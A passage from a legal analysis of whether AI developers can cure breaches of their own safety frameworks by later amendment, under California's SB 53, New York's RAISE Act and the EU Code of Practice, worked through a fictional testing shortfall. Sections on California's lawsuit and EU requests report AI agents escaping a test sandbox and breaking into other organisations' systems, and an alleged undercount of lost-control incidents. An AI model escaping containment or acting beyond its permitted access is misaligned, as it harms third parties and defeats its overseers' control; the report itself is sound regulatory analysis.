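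Courts similarly often read unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them. A framework isn't a contract, though, and a developer facing a penalty of up to a million dollars can object that the state should not punish people under rules whose meaning they couldn't know. This is a serious objection to a rule written by a legislature, but it is much weaker when the accused company wrote the rule. SB 53's exception for good faith covers only statements, not failures to follow the framework.

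A better objection is that if regulators always choose the stricter meaning, companies may stop writing rules that can be read two ways and instead write rules that use words like "appropriate" and are almost impossible to break. Frameworks could then end up with no definite safeguards.

There is also a good case for letting developers clarify. The Preparedness Framework is technical, its rules are spread over several tables and an appendix, and its drafters were writing about models that didn't exist yet. Some of its problems were bound to appear only when a model first triggered a rule. If every explanation were treated as an admission of a breach, companies would decide in private what their rules mean, and the public would learn less than it did from OpenAI's note.

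It is probably fairest to make the developer follow the stricter plausible reading until it has published the looser one. This is less of a burden than it sounds. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have needed either safeguards against misalignment or a documented case that the model lacked autonomy, and it could have avoided both by publishing its note before the internal deployment began. Once published, OpenAI's reading could govern later models. A regulator could still consider an honest mistake when deciding whether to sue or how large a penalty to seek.

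## Applying the California and New York rules

The fictional developer can't rely on clarification, so it escapes liability for the release of 1 March 2027 only if the amendment of 15 March applies retroactively. Neither state's statute has a rule on retroactive amendments, but the wording of California's SB 53 fairly clearly implies that the amendment doesn't cure the departure. The amendment may still affect the size of the penalty, and it changes the rule for later releases. New York's law copies so much of SB 53's wording that the result there should be the same.

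### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's enacted text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists implementing a framework and complying with it as separate duties. A developer implements a testing rule by hiring testers, setting aside time and making someone responsible for the schedule, and complies with it by testing each model for as long as the rule requires. The fictional developer may have had an excellent testing programme and still failed to comply on 1 March.

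The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, third-party assessment and the risks of using its models internally. One is revising the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. Because the developer must comply with the whole framework, it must follow any update procedure it describes there.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to review its framework annually but to update it only "as appropriate", which leaves the outcome of the review to the developer. A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the new text may be less protective than the old one.

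SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what large developers say about their "implementation of, or compliance with" their frameworks. The good-faith exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable under the circumstances, so it doesn't protect a sincere but careless one. The exception probably protects a company that claims compliance based on a plausible reading of its framework, as OpenAI did to Fortune (2026) in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, even if a court later rejects that reading and penalises the company for departing from the framework.

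A separate provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets the penalties. It covers departures from a framework, failures to publish or transmit a required document in compliant form, forbidden statements and failures to report an incident. It doesn't cover the annual review, so a developer that skips the review seems to face no penalty for that alone, unless it also committed to the review in its framework.

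### The case against cure

The penalty provision applies once a developer fails to comply with its framework, and nothing in SB 53 excuses the failure if the developer later changes the text. The omission is significant because the legislature did allow substitutes and later corrections for other duties. A developer that includes its transparency report in a system card "shall be deemed in compliance" with the duty to publish the report. A developer can satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated, provided it declares its intention to do so. A developer that learns more after reporting an incident may file an amended report.

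The rules on transparency reports also suggest which version of a framework governs a release. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report must cover the risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took "to fulfill the requirements" of the framework for that model. On 1 March, the fictional developer could have fulfilled only the requirements in the version with the ten-day rule. Because SB 53 requires the developer to account for its compliance by the day of release, it would make little sense to judge that account against a text adopted two weeks later.

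SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and its findings emphasise transparency, accountability and timely, accurate information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering public bodies to verify what they claim. Officials can only verify a company's conduct against a fixed text. If an amendment could cure a breach, a developer could rewrite its framework after every breach and always be in compliance, so the duty to comply would add almost nothing to the duty to publish.

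A developer probably could not defend a later amendment by arguing that courts traditionally read penalty provisions narrowly. That principle helps a defendant when the words of a statute have two plausible meanings, and it is hard to read "comply" as including breaking a rule and rewriting it two weeks later.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are also hard to reconcile with letting a developer cure a breach by amendment. They cover employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents who have reasonable cause to believe that their company "has violated" the law. Suppose that on 10 March one of these employees reported the four missing days of testing. It would be odd if management could make that accurate report mistaken five days later by amending the framework.

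An amendment can make the developer's position worse. Suppose the fictional framework requires a board safety committee to approve any change in advance, and the chief executive adopts the new testing rule without consulting the committee. The developer has then broken its framework twice, once by releasing the model after six days of testing and once by amending the rule improperly. SB 53 doesn't settle whether the improper amendment takes effect. If the amendment has no effect, the ten-day rule still applies to the developer's next model.

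Much would depend on how the framework describes its update procedure. A developer that writes "we generally consult the committee" has promised very little. But if a developer writes that no change takes effect without the committee's approval, and then amends the framework without it, the Attorney General would have a good argument that the old text is still in force.

### The case for cure or leniency

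SB 53 doesn't specify which version of a framework governs a release, and a developer arguing for cure would start with that gap. The penalty provision refers in the present tense to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". By the time the Attorney General sues, the developer's framework is the amended one, and six days of testing may satisfy it. The developer could add that the legislature let companies decide what their frameworks say because it expected them to learn. On this argument, if ten days was the wrong number, a penalty would punish the company for a drafting error rather than for endangering anyone.

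The argument from the present tense is weak because the same sentence applies to a developer that "fails to report an incident", and nobody would think that filing the report months late erases the missed 15-day deadline. The argument about learning is stronger, but it supports a small penalty better than a cure. A company that discovers a bad rule in its framework can amend it before the next release, and the fictional developer could have done so in February.

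The developer might do better to argue that the ten-day rule was never a firm commitment. Under SB 53, a framework must describe how a developer "approaches" certain subjects, and a description of normal practice leaves room for exceptions. This would be a good defence if the framework said that outside testing "typically" lasts ten days, but the fictional framework requires ten days for any second-tier model. The argument also concerns only what the old text meant, so the amendment would not support it.

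The developer is more likely to reduce the penalty than to avoid liability. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty but no minimum, and it ties the amount to the "severity of the violation" without defining severity. A court could reasonably consider how far the developer fell short, how much danger this created, whether anyone acted deliberately and what the developer did on discovering the problem. If the fictional developer had commissioned the four missing days of testing as soon as it noticed the shortfall, and the testers had found nothing new, that would be good evidence that the departure did little harm.

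The amendment is much weaker evidence, because the developer wrote it already knowing what the rule needed to permit. If the developer had changed the requirement to six days and published data showing that testers rarely find anything after the fifth day, a court might well conclude that the old rule was excessive. The amendment's actual wording, "of suitable length", gives a court no reason to conclude that. A court could even count the amendment against the developer, since it replaced a rule that outsiders could check with one they can't.

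California's Attorney General can also decide not to sue, and nobody else can recover the SB 53 penalty. His office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws while it investigated OpenAI, but it isn't known to have sought an SB 53 penalty from any developer. A developer that departs slightly from its framework, promptly admits it and adopts a sensible new rule might therefore never face a case. Such leniency would not cure the breach, because the violation would still exist and the office could change its mind within whatever time limit applies.

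### The gap between adoption and publication

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a new version of its framework, and outsiders may be unable to read that version in the meantime. If the developer releases a model during that period, the version that applies depends on whether the new text binds the developer from adoption or from publication.

SB 53's definition of a framework favours the adoption date. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The protocols must be documented, but the definition doesn't mention publication. The 30-day rule fits this reading because a developer first "makes" a modification and then publishes "the modified frontier AI framework", which implies that the modified framework exists before publication.

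The argument for the publication date is that a developer's central duty under SB 53 is to write, implement, comply with and publish a single framework, so the text it follows should be the text the public can read. Otherwise, people might check a release against a rule the developer had already dropped in private. A court that took seriously the instruction to construe the law liberally might find this persuasive.

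The adoption date still seems the better reading of the words, though it can have uncomfortable results. Suppose the fictional developer releases another second-tier model on 22 March, again after six days of testing, and publishes its amendment on 14 April. If the amendment took effect on adoption, the second release may well comply with the framework, even though the developer's website keeps showing the ten-day rule for another 23 days.

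Other duties make this kind of secrecy difficult. The developer has to publish a transparency report with the second model, and it can hardly describe how it met the framework's requirements without revealing that one of them has changed. If it presents the old text to customers as current, it also risks making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A cautious developer would publish an amendment before relying on it, and then the choice between the two dates wouldn't matter.

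The ten-day rule was in force at the release of 1 March on either reading, because the developer adopted the amendment two weeks later and can't have published it before then.

### Backdated amendments

The fictional developer might try to change this result by backdating the amendment, adopting the new text on 15 March and stating in it that the rule has applied since 22 February. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid backdated effective dates. But on 1 March the company's documented protocols still required ten days, and it couldn't have complied with a text that didn't exist yet. Although a developer has wide freedom to decide what its framework requires, the statute determines whether the state can penalise a failure to follow it.

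A false adoption date would be more serious, and the 30-day publication period makes it tempting. After noticing the shortfall on 8 March, the developer could claim that it had adopted the new rule on Friday 26 February. It would then have until 28 March to publish the rule, so the lack of a published amendment on the day of the release would not disprove the claim. If the claim were true and the amendment took effect on adoption, the release might have complied. An investigator would therefore want to see the minutes of the meeting that approved the change, the document's editing history and the instructions to the testing team. If those records showed that the claim was false, the developer would have made a false statement as well as departing from its framework, and it could not plead good faith.

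### Material changes and their justification

The 30-day duty applies only to a "material" modification. SB 53 doesn't define "material", though it also uses the word for risks, changes to a model and false statements. A sensible test is whether the change would matter to someone who uses the framework to judge what the developer has to do. Correcting a spelling mistake wouldn't be material under this test, but replacing ten days with "suitable length" clearly would be, because it removes the only number that an outsider could check.

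Other changes are harder to classify. A developer might replace "outside experts" with "qualified assessors" while planning to keep using the same firms. This change is probably material because it alters what the framework requires and would let the developer use its own staff later, although the developer could argue that nothing has changed in practice.

The developer is the first to judge whether a change is material, and it has an incentive to call the change minor because it would then not have to justify it or meet the 30-day deadline. It would presumably still have to publish the new wording at some point, since the general duty to publish a framework has no exception for small edits.

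SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification. A single sentence might be enough, and no provision expressly requires the developer to mention a recent departure from its framework. The ban on misleading statements may therefore do more to make developers candid. If the fictional developer justified its new rule by writing that "experience has shown ten days to be unnecessary", when its only experience was one release that broke the old rule, the statement would seriously mislead readers about how it manages risk.

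### Counting the violations in the fictional case

If California hasn't changed the statute by March 2027, the 1 March release is one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Whether there are other violations depends mostly on what the developer did after the release.

The developer had to publish a transparency report by 1 March that included the extent of the outside evaluators' involvement. If it reported six days of testing, it made no false statement, but the report was evidence that it had departed from its framework. If it reported ten days, or wrote that it had tested the model as its framework required, the statement was false. The good-faith exception might still protect the developer, because it didn't notice the shortfall until 8 March. It would have to show that its belief was reasonable, which would be difficult if nobody had compared the testing schedule with the framework.

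From 8 March the developer knows the truth, so it can't repeat the claim in good faith. It is less clear whether merely leaving the original report uncorrected violates the ban, because SB 53 forbids a developer to "make" a false statement but doesn't expressly require it to withdraw one. The safest course is to correct the report.

After 15 March, the developer might announce that "the model complies with our framework". This could be true of the amended text, but most readers would take it to mean that the developer had followed its rules when it released the model. The attempt to cure the first violation could therefore become a second one. The developer might argue that its lawyers sincerely believed an amendment could cure a breach, a view no court had yet rejected. It would face much less legal risk if it disclosed that it had tested for six days, that the framework then required ten,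 and that it had since changed the rule.

The developer must publish the amended framework and its justification by 14 April, 30 days after adoption and 44 days after the release. If it misses that deadline, it probably commits another violation, because the penalty provision covers failure to publish a required document. Meeting the deadline avoids this extra penalty but does not affect the penalty for the original breach.

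In California, the developer would face at most $3 million in penalties for the release, one false statement and late publication combined. That is 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue that a company must exceed to count as a large developer. The maximum would rise to $4 million if the developer had also ignored its own procedure for amendments, and could rise further if a court counted each false statement separately. A developer that made no false statements, followed its procedure and published on time would face at most $1 million, for the release.

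It is harder to say whether the breach ended on 1 March or continued afterwards. The fictional rule required ten days of testing before release, so the developer could break it only once for this model, at release. But SB 53 requires a framework that "applies to" the developer's frontier models, which presumably include models already on the market. The Attorney General could therefore argue that the developer kept violating its framework for as long as it offered an insufficiently tested model.

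The wording of the fictional rule favours treating the breach as single and completed. A rule against "making available" an untested model would better support treating it as continuing. Even then, SB 53 sets its maximum penalty per violation, not per day, so a court would probably treat a long breach as a single, more severe violation. Whether the breach is continuing could also affect when the time limit for a lawsuit starts.

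If the breach did continue, and six days counts as "suitable", the amendment ended the violation on 15 March, but the developer would remain liable for the two weeks before that. It could have withdrawn the model instead, or at least completed the tests. Four more working days of testing, starting on 9 March, would have finished on 12 March, before the developer adopted its amendment.

### Weakening a framework for the future

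Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, has criticised SB 53 because a developer can drop a commitment by publishing a change. The criticism is largely right about future models. The fictional developer can replace its ten-day rule with almost no rule, as long as its framework still covers the ten required subjects. It must give reasons for the change, but they don't have to be good reasons. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards itself, which would limit this freedom.

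The criticism doesn't show that a developer can escape liability for a commitment it has already broken. If the fictional developer had adopted its amendment on 26 February, it could have tested for six days and released the model lawfully on 1 March, assuming that amendments bind from adoption. It broke the law because it waited until 15 March, although the model, the tests and the danger to the public are the same in both cases.

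This distinction, which may look arbitrary, gives a developer a reason to consider the question before a release, when someone in the company can still object and the tests can still continue. The public benefits less than it should, because even in the lawful version the developer could have waited until 28 March to publish the new framework, almost four weeks after the model came out. The group's criticism is most persuasive on this point, since a developer can weaken a rule, rely on the weaker version and explain the change only afterwards.

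### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act has the same rules as SB 53 on compliance and revision, including the 30-day period for publishing a material modification. It also restricts misleading statements. The arguments about cure therefore apply to it almost unchanged, and the same uncertainty arises about adoption and publication dates.

New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. In the fictional case, if the release, false statement and late publication all count as violations, the developer could owe up to $7 million in New York, on top of the $3 million in California. It could argue that the higher maximum applies only if a court has already penalised an earlier violation, which would reduce the New York maximum to $3 million in total.

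The final version of the Act gave the new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to issue regulations. That version was a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that New York uses to revise a law the governor has already signed. The office might use this power to define a material modification or specify when a new version of a framework takes effect, if a court accepts that these details fall within the office's authority. A rule that no amendment takes effect before publication would close the 30-day gap in New York.

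California has no obvious counterpart. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. It also calls for the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to define "material". Unless the legislature acts, California's courts will probably have to decide what "material" means. They wouldn't have to follow a New York regulation, but a sensible one would help them interpret California's nearly identical wording.

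### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Other laws besides SB 53 apply when a developer breaks its safety promises. The caption of California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack cites unfair competition and public nuisance law. The complaint's opening allegations don't mention SB 53 or describe the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly breached as a safety framework.

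One likely reason for relying on older laws is that SB 53's incident-reporting duty does not clearly cover the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute is slightly broader, because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. Still, the state would have had to prove both the deception and the increased risk.

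The older laws also offer different remedies. According to Xinhua, the Attorney General is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The state would have to prove 200 violations against both named defendants to reach SB 53's $1 million. But SB 53's penalty provision offers only money, while a court order could change how OpenAI tests its models.

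OpenAI could not defeat these claims by amending its framework. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. A court would compare those assurances with what OpenAI was doing when it gave them, and a later amendment can't change whether they were true then. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had publicly disclosed only 27, a discrepancy that amending the framework would not correct.

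The nuisance claim depends even less on the framework, because it concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly created for other people's computer systems. The attack would have been just as dangerous if OpenAI's documents had permitted every step of the testing, so the state doesn't need to prove that OpenAI departed from any framework.

SB 53 leaves room for such cases because its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. The Attorney General might therefore treat a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law and seek a court order that SB 53 doesn't provide. A developer would object that the legislature had already chosen the penalty for breaking a framework. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 reserves only its own civil penalty to actions brought under its terms. In the fictional case, a false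 claim about ten days of testing could lead to a lawsuit under either statute, and SB 53's good-faith exception covers only its ban on misleading statements.

Later changes could still influence what a court orders OpenAI to do. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI can show that these measures work, it can argue that a court has less reason to impose new ones. That argument depends on what the company now does in its test environments, and it does not affect the claims for penalties and profits from the earlier period.

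## Applying the EU Code of Practice

The fictional developer also offers its model in the European Union, where departing from a framework doesn't lead directly to a penalty as it does in California and New York. The developer's commitment to follow its framework comes from the voluntary Code of Practice rather than the AI Act, so the release of 1 March could breach the Code without breaching the Act. The Code is more explicit about departures than SB 53 because it requires signatories to record their own departures from their frameworks.

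### The legal weight of a signature

The Code "does not impose obligations" beyond those in the Act, according to the European Commission's questions and answers about it. Companies sign because the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

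*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a company could follow every measure and still break the law. A signatory that departs from its framework could probably still comply with the Act, but it would lose the easiest way of showing this. It would have to try to prove that it managed the risks adequately, as companies that never signed must do.

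The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign. Some signatories may not have taken on the safety chapter, which the Commission treats as optional for companies without models that pose systemic risk. When drafting the chapter, its chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models.

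The AI Office promised signatories a year of leniency, during which it would not treat them as having broken their commitments if they didn't fully implement the Code immediately after signing. That year ended on 2 August 2026, seven months before the fictional release.

### From writing a framework to changing it

Measure 1.1 requires a framework to describe how it will be updated and how the developer will determine that an update is "confirmed". The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter defines a confirmed update as one that has received the required approvals under the applicable governance procedures. This helps with improper amendments, a problem that SB 53 leaves open. If the fictional framework requires a board safety committee to approve changes, and the chief executive adopts the new testing rule alone, the update isn't confirmed and the ten-day rule presumably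 still applies to the developer's next model.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories "will implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework". They must also complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. They identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The developer might argue that it did all of this before 1 March. The sentence about implementation continues "as specified in the following paragraphs", and those paragraphs describe a process but don't set a number of testing days. On this reading, the developer promised only to run the process, not to follow every detail of its framework. The wording gives this argument some support, but Measure 1.3 requires the developer to account for departures from the framework itself, which makes the argument hard to sustain.

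Measure 1.3 also requires each update to have a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and the date of the change. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires reasons even for immaterial changes. A developer that replaced "outside experts" with "qualified assessors" would have to explain the change even if it considered the phrases equivalent.

Measure 1.4 requires the developer to give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework, and to any update, within five business days of confirming either. This deadline is much shorter than the 30 days SB 53 allows for publication, but Measure 1.4 gives access only to the AI Office.

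### The Framework assessment

The Code also requires a developer to review its framework, through a Framework assessment, every 12 months from the day it placed the model on the market. The developer must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, "has been or will be materially undermined".

The Code gives three examples of grounds for an early assessment:

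- The developer is about to change how it builds models in a way that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, suggests that the risks are already unacceptable.
- The risks have changed or are likely to change materially, for instance because a safeguard has stopped working well or a model has gained new capabilities.

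None of these examples is a simple procedural failure like the fictional one. The developer could therefore argue that four missing days of testing didn't "materially" undermine its adherence, and that it may wait for the annual review. But the examples aren't exhaustive, and the measure lists adherence separately from adequacy. The developer also skipped 40% of a test that its framework made a condition of release, which seems material in any ordinary sense.

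A departure from the framework has to be material to trigger an early assessment, but showing that it was immaterial would only delay the assessment. The assessment has two parts. One is on adequacy, meaning whether the framework suits the risks of the developer's models now and over the next 12 months. The part on adherence must cover "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last assessment, so the developer must record even an immaterial departure.

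The developer must also identify what it still needs to do to keep following its framework. If these unfinished measures or its past departures create a risk of future non-adherence, it must make a remediation plan. In the fictional case, the team may have released the model early because nobody compared the testing schedule with the framework. This could easily happen again, so the plan might require someone to check the number of days against the framework before each release.

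A cynical developer could amend its framework to require only testing "of suitable length", then claim that it needs no plan because it is now very unlikely to breach the framework. But this should come to light in the adequacy half of the assessment, where the developer has to explain why such a loose rule is appropriate for a model that could help with cyberattacks.

### Recording a departure without erasing it

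These rules are hard to reconcile with the idea that an amendment cures a departure. If the developer could measure its past conduct against its latest text, it could amend the framework after each breach and then truthfully report no non-adherence, leaving the record empty in the cases where it would be most useful. The version numbers and dates of change also make sense only if a reader may need to know which text applied on a particular day.

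The order of events in Measure 1.3 supports the same conclusion. A developer must update its framework "without undue delay" after an assessment, so an assessment can find a departure and lead directly to an amendment. It would be strange if that amendment invalidated the finding that prompted it. The Code also allows updates at other times, so the fictional developer didn't breach the Code merely by amending its framework before the assessment.

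A developer arguing for cure would point out that the Code has no rule about which version of a framework applies to earlier conduct and no penalty for departures. Remediation plans concern only future non-adherence. The developer could say that once it has recorded the departure, made a plan and updated its framework, it has done everything the Code requires and nothing is left to enforce.

This is a good argument that the developer has complied with Measure 1.3. But the developer had already failed under Measure 1.2 on 1 March, and the later paperwork presupposes that failure. It is unsurprising that the Code doesn't mention liability, because the Code is voluntary and any fine would come from the Act. When the Commission wanted to excuse signatories during the first year, it announced this and set an end date. It has announced nothing similar for developers who amend their frameworks.

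One of the chapter's recitals provides that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The drafters gave no such assurance about recording non-adherence. That probably doesn't make every entry an admission of wrongdoing, but a company's lawyers might worry that it does and include as little detail as possible. The Commission therefore has a good reason to be lenient with developers who record their departures candidly, although leniency would not cure the breach.

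### Updates shortly before a release

Measure 1.1 requires a developer to confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. For the 1 March release, the deadline is 15 February. The rule plainly covers a developer's first framework, but it is less clear whether it covers an update made in the two weeks before release.

The wording suggests that the rule doesn't apply to updates. It appears in the measure on creating a framework and refers only to "the Framework", whereas Measure 1.4 mentions "updates thereof". Applying the rule to every update would also have an unwelcome effect, because a developer that discovered a new danger ten days before a release would have to either postpone the release to tighten its framework or wait until after the release to tighten it.

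The opposing argument relies on the chapter's purpose, which a recital instructs readers to keep in mind when interpreting it. A deadline for confirming the framework achieves little if the developer can confirm a strict text on time and replace it with a loose one the evening before the release. A sensible compromise would let late updates strengthen the rules for an imminent release but not weaken them. The Code doesn't make this distinction, but the AI Office could adopt it in guidance, which signatories have agreed to take into account when interpreting the chapter.

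The amendment of 15 March came after the release, so the answer makes no difference to it. The answer would matter if the developer had adopted its looser rule on 26 February, three days before the release. In California, that would probably have made six days of testing lawful. In the European Union, the change would have come too late for this model if the two-week rule covers updates that weaken a framework. A second model released on 22 March would have the same problem, because the developer confirmed the new rule only a week earlier.

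### A floor under amendments

The Code limits how far a developer can weaken its framework, because updates must keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art". SB 53 sets almost no such limit. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice is what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks at a given time.

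This definition offers some protection if the whole industry lowers its standards. Providers could all come to accept shorter tests as best practice, but the state of the art also depends on research, which they don't fully control. The protection is only partial because much of the relevant research takes place inside the same companies.

A developer may still relax a rule for good reasons. Under the recitals, a more efficient method can advance the state of the art if it achieves equal or better safety. If the fictional developer could show that six days of well-designed testing finds as much as ten days of the older kind, a six-day rule might well be acceptable. The developer would have to keep its justification in case the AI Office asked for it.

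"Of suitable length" is much harder to defend as state of the art. The developer's best argument is that the Code repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines partly as "suitable", and requires only a "high-level description" of the developer's processes, so the framework may never have needed to mention ten days. But the Code uses broad terms because it applies to many companies, each of which is supposed to work out the details for its own models. A framework that repeats the broad term leaves that work undone. The chapter's own standards for evaluations and outside evaluators would also still apply, however loosely the developer wrote its framework.

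The limit is weaker in practice than its wording suggests, because the state-of-the-art requirement applies to the framework as a whole, and a regulator may hesitate to fault a long document over one vague phrase. The AI Office would have a stronger case if the developer's main competitors promised a specific period of outside testing.

### Reports on individual models

A signatory must also give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a particular model's risks acceptable. The report describes how the developer conducted its evaluations and what access and resources it gave outside evaluators, and it includes any available reports from them. An official comparing the Model Report with the framework would have a good chance of noticing that testing had lasted six days instead of ten.

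The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report. If the fictional developer used this extension, it would already know about the shortfall when it submitted the full report, so it couldn't claim to believe that it had tested for ten days.

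If the developer had already submitted the full report, Measure 7.6 may require an update. The duty applies when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined, for example because its risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The developer would probably have such grounds if its case relied on ten days of outside testing, but it might not if other evidence was strong enough to support the same conclusion.

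To update the Model Report, the developer has to repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. If it can no longer show that the risks are acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary and add safeguards before proceeding. The obvious way to show that the risks are acceptable is to complete the missing tests, which amending the framework does not do.

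### The fictional case under the Code

The Code doesn't define a business day. The following dates are counted from the day after confirmation, excluding weekends. They assume that the developer properly confirmed its amendment on 15 March and that this is its first model on the European market.

| Date | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer completes its full risk assessment and gives the AI Office a Model Report, or an interim version if it is using the extension |
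| 22 March 2027 | The developer gives the AI Office unredacted access to the amended framework, and to the full Model Report if it used the whole extension |
| 1 September 2027 | The developer updates the Model Report, if the model is still among its most capable and no exception applies |
| 1 March 2028 | The developer completes a Framework assessment, even if the shortfall was too minor to require an earlier one |
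| 1 March 2037 | The ten-year minimum period for keeping detailed records of the model's evaluations ends |

The changelog must give the reason for the amendment. The developer noticed the four-day shortfall on 8 March and dropped the ten-day rule a week later, so the shortfall was almost certainly part of the reason. A changelog that mentioned only "greater flexibility" for evaluators would be incomplete. If the developer could produce January drafts proposing the same change, it might honestly give a different reason, and the shortfall would then appear only in the Framework assessment.

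The developer has to record in the assessment that outside testers had six days instead of the ten its framework required, and why it released the model anyway. The measure covers adherence since the last assessment, so the developer can't leave the episode out on the ground that its current framework no longer contains the rule.

The Code doesn't expressly require the developer to send this assessment to the AI Office, as it does with frameworks, Model Reports and reports of serious incidents. But the developer must keep track of its key risk decisions so it can demonstrate adherence on request. The AI Office will also archive every framework it receives, so it shouldn't need outside monitors or web captures to find out what an earlier version required.

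The public is in a worse position. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework, its Model Reports and their updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The measure sets no deadline for publication, and the signatory may remove sensitive commercial information. Europeans might therefore learn about the ten-day rule and its replacement only because the fictional developer has to publish the same framework in California.

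### What the Commission can do about a departure

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and documents, access models to evaluate them, require measures to reduce risk and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

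The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the fictional case, these powers may be more useful than a fine, because the Commission could press for the missing tests while the model is still on the market. The amended framework would hardly help the developer resist, since the Commission would be concerned with the model's risks, not with whether "suitable length" now covers six days.

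The Commission is unlikely to begin with a fine. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice", and the Commission may use its formal powers if those discussions aren't enough. Its capacity is also limited. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the group Pour Demain that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate, and a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Employees may make up for some of this shortfall. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a secure channel where people who work with AI providers can report possible violations.

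Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In a speech in October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The fictional developer's shortfall is in external evaluation.

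The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. By 6 December the Commission had taken no further formal step against either company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations into the break-ins might open in December or January. Neither company is known to have responded to the Commission by amending its safety framework.

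The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it applies to the two incidents at all because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's recital on research, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, also says that research should comply with "applicable Union law". That phrase probably doesn't settle the matter, because it would be circular to use it to apply the Act to research that the Act exempts.

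The exemption would help the fictional developer much less. It cut its testing short and then placed the model on the European market. The Code required it to follow its framework and complete its risk assessment first.

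## Comparing how other fields of law treat later changes

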